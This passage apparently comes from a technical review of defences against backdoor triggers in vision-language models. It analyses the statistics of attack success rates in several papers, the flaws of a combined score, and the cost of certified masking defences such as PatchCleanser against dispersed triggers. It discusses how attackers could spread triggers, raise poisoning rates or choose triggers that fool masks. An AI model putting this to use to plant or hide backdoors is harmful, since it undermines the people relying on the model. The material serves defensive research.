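A confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a measured one. Zhang and colleagues probably used 256 test images, so an ASR of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4% at the 95% level. If Jiang and colleagues tested 2,017 questions, the interval is about 2.3% to 3.8% for two triggers and 2.8% to 4.5% for three.

These intervals account only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs, which could be larger. Jiang and colleagues also trained single-trigger models with different amounts of poisoned data. With PurMM running, ASR was 1.14% when 5% of the examples carried the trigger, 0.84% at 10% and 2.88% at 15%. The last figure is almost the same as the 2.93% they measured with two triggers, so adding poisoned data, which has nothing to do with dispersal, raised ASR by nearly as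 much as adding a second trigger did.

More poisoned data may have made the backdoor harder to remove, or the models may have differed by chance. Suppose ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which is roughly the spread of those three figures. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the rise of 2.1 points from one trigger to two would be well within normal variation. With five runs of each arrangement, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and a 2.1-point rise would be fairly clear evidence that dispersal helped.

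The spread of three runs is a very rough guide, since the runs also differed in their poisoning rates. But it weakens a comparison that seemed reliable when the only uncertainty considered came from the limited number of test questions.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy repeated their main single-trigger tests with five seeds. For the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate had a standard deviation of 0.41 percentage points, so the 0.15-point difference between one trigger and two is too small to distinguish from variation between runs. They don't report the spread for the two-trigger test.

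### What the four papers report

The table describes the test in each paper that is closest to using dispersed triggers. CleanSight has no test with several patches in one image, so its column describes the tests with training penalties.

| | Februus | PurMM | CleanSight | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | One trigger in several pieces | Two or three squares | Three training penalties | Two separate triggers |
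| ASR without the defence | Yes | Single trigger only | Yes | Yes |
| ASR with the defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of triggers varied | No | One to three | No | One and two |
| Trigger size varied | Single trigger only | No | No | Single trigger only |
| Relative strength varied | No | No | No | No |
| ASR of each trigger or piece alone | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| Share of trigger located | No | No | No | No |
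| Area erased | No | No | No | No |
| Clean performance | With and without defence | With defence only | False alarms only | With and without defence |
| Recovery performance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Other defences on the same attack | No | No | No | Yes |
| Repeated training runs | No | No | No | Single trigger only |
| Confidence intervals | No | No | No | No |

The entries for PurMM and Februus refer to the main text of each paper.

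None of the four papers reports how much of the triggers the defence located or how much of the image it erased. Those two figures would settle several open questions about these defences, including whether CleanSight stops some attacks by erasing most of the image. CleanSight's detection rates don't show this because they count images, not tokens.

Zhang and colleagues set the detector's threshold to flag about 1% of clean images, but in their adaptive tests it flagged between 0% and 8%. The rate was highest when the attacker used the patch and the uniformity penalty. One possible reason is that only two of the 200 clean examples lie beyond the 99th percentile, so the threshold depends heavily on a few images. The penalty may also have changed how the model treats clean images. In either case, a defender who needs a low false-alarm rate would have to use a larger clean set or a higher threshold,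 and a higher threshold would make it easier for the attacker to evade detection.

### How a combined score misleads

Jiang and colleagues' trade-off score, the average of clean performance and 100 minus ASR, fell from 91.90 with one trigger to 88.60 with two. About 2.3 of the 3.3 points come from lower clean performance, which the attacker's extra trigger can't have affected directly, and only about one point comes from higher ASR. The drop in the score is therefore a poor measure of how much dispersal helped the attacker. With three triggers, the score was 88.70, slightly better than with two, even though more of the attacks succeeded.

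A useless defence can also do well on this score. A system that replied to every question with a blank would have a clean performance of zero and an ASR of zero, so it would score 50. On LLaVA-1.5 with ScienceQA, that is higher than any of the five methods that Jiang and colleagues compared with PurMM, the best of which, ZIP, scored 49.31.

For captions, the formula averages a percentage based on ASR with a CIDEr score, which isn't a percentage and can exceed 100. On COCO captions with the patch trigger, CleanSight had a clean score of 133.28 and an ASR of zero, so the formula gives 116.64, although it seems an ideal defence should score 100.

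If a single number is needed, recovery performance is a better choice for question answering. An image counts towards it only if the model answers correctly, so both a successful attack and a damaged picture lower it. PurMM's recovery performance was less than two points lower with two or three triggers than with one. Clean performance still has to appear beside it, because a defence could do well on triggered images and badly on all others.

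### A guarantee instead of an attack

A failed attack can't prove that a defence is safe, because a better attack might succeed. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no attack of a stated kind can change the model's answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a certified defence against adversarial patches, which can contain any pattern and appear anywhere in the image. It covers each place where the patch could be, rather than trying to find the patch.

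The first step is to choose a set of masks so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and the masks move s pixels at a time, each mask has to be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide, a rule that *PatchCURE* (2023) restates. For a 21-pixel trigger on a 336-pixel image, six positions in each direction give 36 masks. The masks then move 53 pixels at a time, and each is 73 pixels wide and hides 4.7% of the image.

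The defence then works as follows:

1. It applies each mask separately and classifies the 36 masked images. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the most common one and adds every mask in turn as a second cover. If all of these two-mask images get the same label as the first mask alone, it outputs that label.
3. If no dissenting label passes this test, it outputs the most common one.

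To certify a clean test image, the defender checks that the model classifies it correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask used twice. If it does, no patch of the permitted size can make the defence give a wrong answer. The proof depends on a mask m that covers the patch completely, because then:

attacked image with m = clean image with m

The two images are identical pixel for pixel, so the model must give them the same label, which the check has already shown to be correct. At least one masked image therefore always gets the correct label. If the most common label is wrong, m produces a different label and passes the test in step 2, because the model still classifies the image correctly after any second mask is added. A wrong minority label can't pass, because adding m as the second mask restores the correct label.

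On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, and Xiang and colleagues could certify 62.1% against any square patch covering up to 2% of the image. The other correctly classified images may or may not be vulnerable. Certifying an image requires its correct label, so the certified rate is an estimate for a whole set of images, not a guarantee for a new one. The rate is also a lower bound on robustness, whereas the best known attack gives an upper bound.

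### Why the proof survives a backdoor

Xiang and colleagues designed PatchCleanser for models without a backdoor, but their proof makes no assumption about how the model was trained. Once a mask covers the trigger, the model receives the same input as it would from the clean image with the same mask, so its output is the same however strongly training has tied the trigger to the attacker's answer. The proof holds only if the trigger fits under the masks, the model always gives the same output for the same input, and the test images don't already contain the trigger.

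The guarantee does not cover a trigger that spans the whole picture, such as the faint Hello Kitty blend, or a patch larger than the defender assumed.

The colour of the masks matters too, because black masks may activate a backdoor whose trigger is a black square. The certificate would remain valid, but the model would misclassify masked clean images, so few or none would be certified. An attacker who knows the mask colour could choose such a trigger deliberately, but the defender would notice the low certified accuracy and could choose another colour.

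The same proof doesn't work for PurMM or CleanSight, even if they found every trigger token. They act after the encoder has mixed information between patches, so the surviving tokens still differ from those of a clean image. *PatchCURE* applies the masks to an intermediate feature map instead of the pixels, but this gives a guarantee only if the defender knows which features the patch could have reached. Some earlier certified defences ensured this by using networks in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image, which limited their accuracy. In LLaVA-1.5's encoder, a feature can depend on any part of the image, so the defender would have to mask pixels.

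### The cost of several triggers

A certificate for one patch doesn't apply to several smaller ones. Three 21-pixel squares take up 1.2% of a 336-pixel image, well below the 2% patch size in PatchCleanser's certificate, but if they are far apart, no single mask can cover them all. The defender then has to treat each combination of masks as one larger mask.

With 36 masks, covering one region takes 36 masked images. Two triggers can lie under two different masks or under the same one, which makes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 combinations. Three triggers make 36 × 37 × 38 / 6 = 8,436. Some of these combinations mask the same area, so an implementation that skips duplicates would need only 7,806 images.

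This many masked images are enough to detect an attack. If they all get the same label, it must be the one the model gives without the triggers. Minority Reports, an earlier defence that Xiang and colleagues discuss, raises an alarm when the labels disagree. But an attacker can cause an alarm on every image and so prevent the system from classifying anything.

Guaranteeing the correct answer takes more computation, because the proof requires pairs of these combinations. The table shows both amounts for the 21-pixel trigger. The last column gives the largest share of the image that the masks can hide at once during certification.

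| Triggers | Masked images to detect an attack | Masked images to certify a correct answer | Largest share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36 | 666 | 9% |
| Two | 666 | about 67,000 | 19% |
| Three | 8,436 | about 2.4 million | 28% |

If a vision-language model took half a second per masked image, checking one query would take 18 seconds for an attack with one trigger, about five and a half minutes for two triggers and 70 minutes for three. PurMM runs the model only twice.

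Using fewer masks would leave fewer combinations to test, but each mask would have to be larger. With three positions in each direction, nine masks are enough, and three triggers need at most 165 combinations. Each mask would then be 126 pixels wide and hide 14% of the image, so three could hide 42%, and many questions would become unanswerable.

Several triggers thus make a certificate much harder to obtain, because it has to cover every arrangement of triggers that an attacker could choose. They gave the attacker only a small advantage in PurMM's test, but that test covered just two arrangements.

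*PatchDEMUX* (2025) described PatchCleanser as the state of the art among certified patch defences for classifiers that give one label per image. Xiang and colleagues also analyse attackers who can place two patches anywhere, but their certified accuracy of 62.1% is for one patch. It therefore doesn't show how well the defence handles dispersed triggers. To measure that, the defender would have to repeat the calculation with masks that cover all the triggers.

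### Certifying free-form text

PatchCleanser has to check whether two answers are the same, which is easy for class labels but hard for sentences. A model might caption one masked image "a dog runs on grass" and another "a brown dog in a field". Both could be correct, but an exact comparison would count them as a disagreement. The caption should also change if a mask hides the dog, since the dog is no longer visible.

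The defender could compare meanings instead of words, but the guarantee would then depend on the method of comparison. If that method is another model, an attacker may be able to fool it. It would be simpler to certify only that the attacker's phrase doesn't appear, but the defender doesn't know the phrase.

PatchDEMUX extends the approach to classifiers that give several labels to one image. A defender could use a similar method to certify a list of the objects in a caption, but the rest of the text would remain uncertified. An attack such as TrojVLM, which inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise accurate caption, could then succeed without changing any object on the list.

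Multiple-choice questions are a more practical place to start. The defender can treat the model as an ordinary classifier by restricting it to the permitted options and always taking the most probable one. ScienceQA, the dataset in PurMM's multi-trigger test, is multiple-choice. Certifying 200 of its questions against one 21-pixel trigger would take 133,200 masked images, or about 18 hours at half a second each. Certifying the same questions against two triggers would take more than 13 million images and about 77 days on one machine, though a laboratory with many processors could still manage it.
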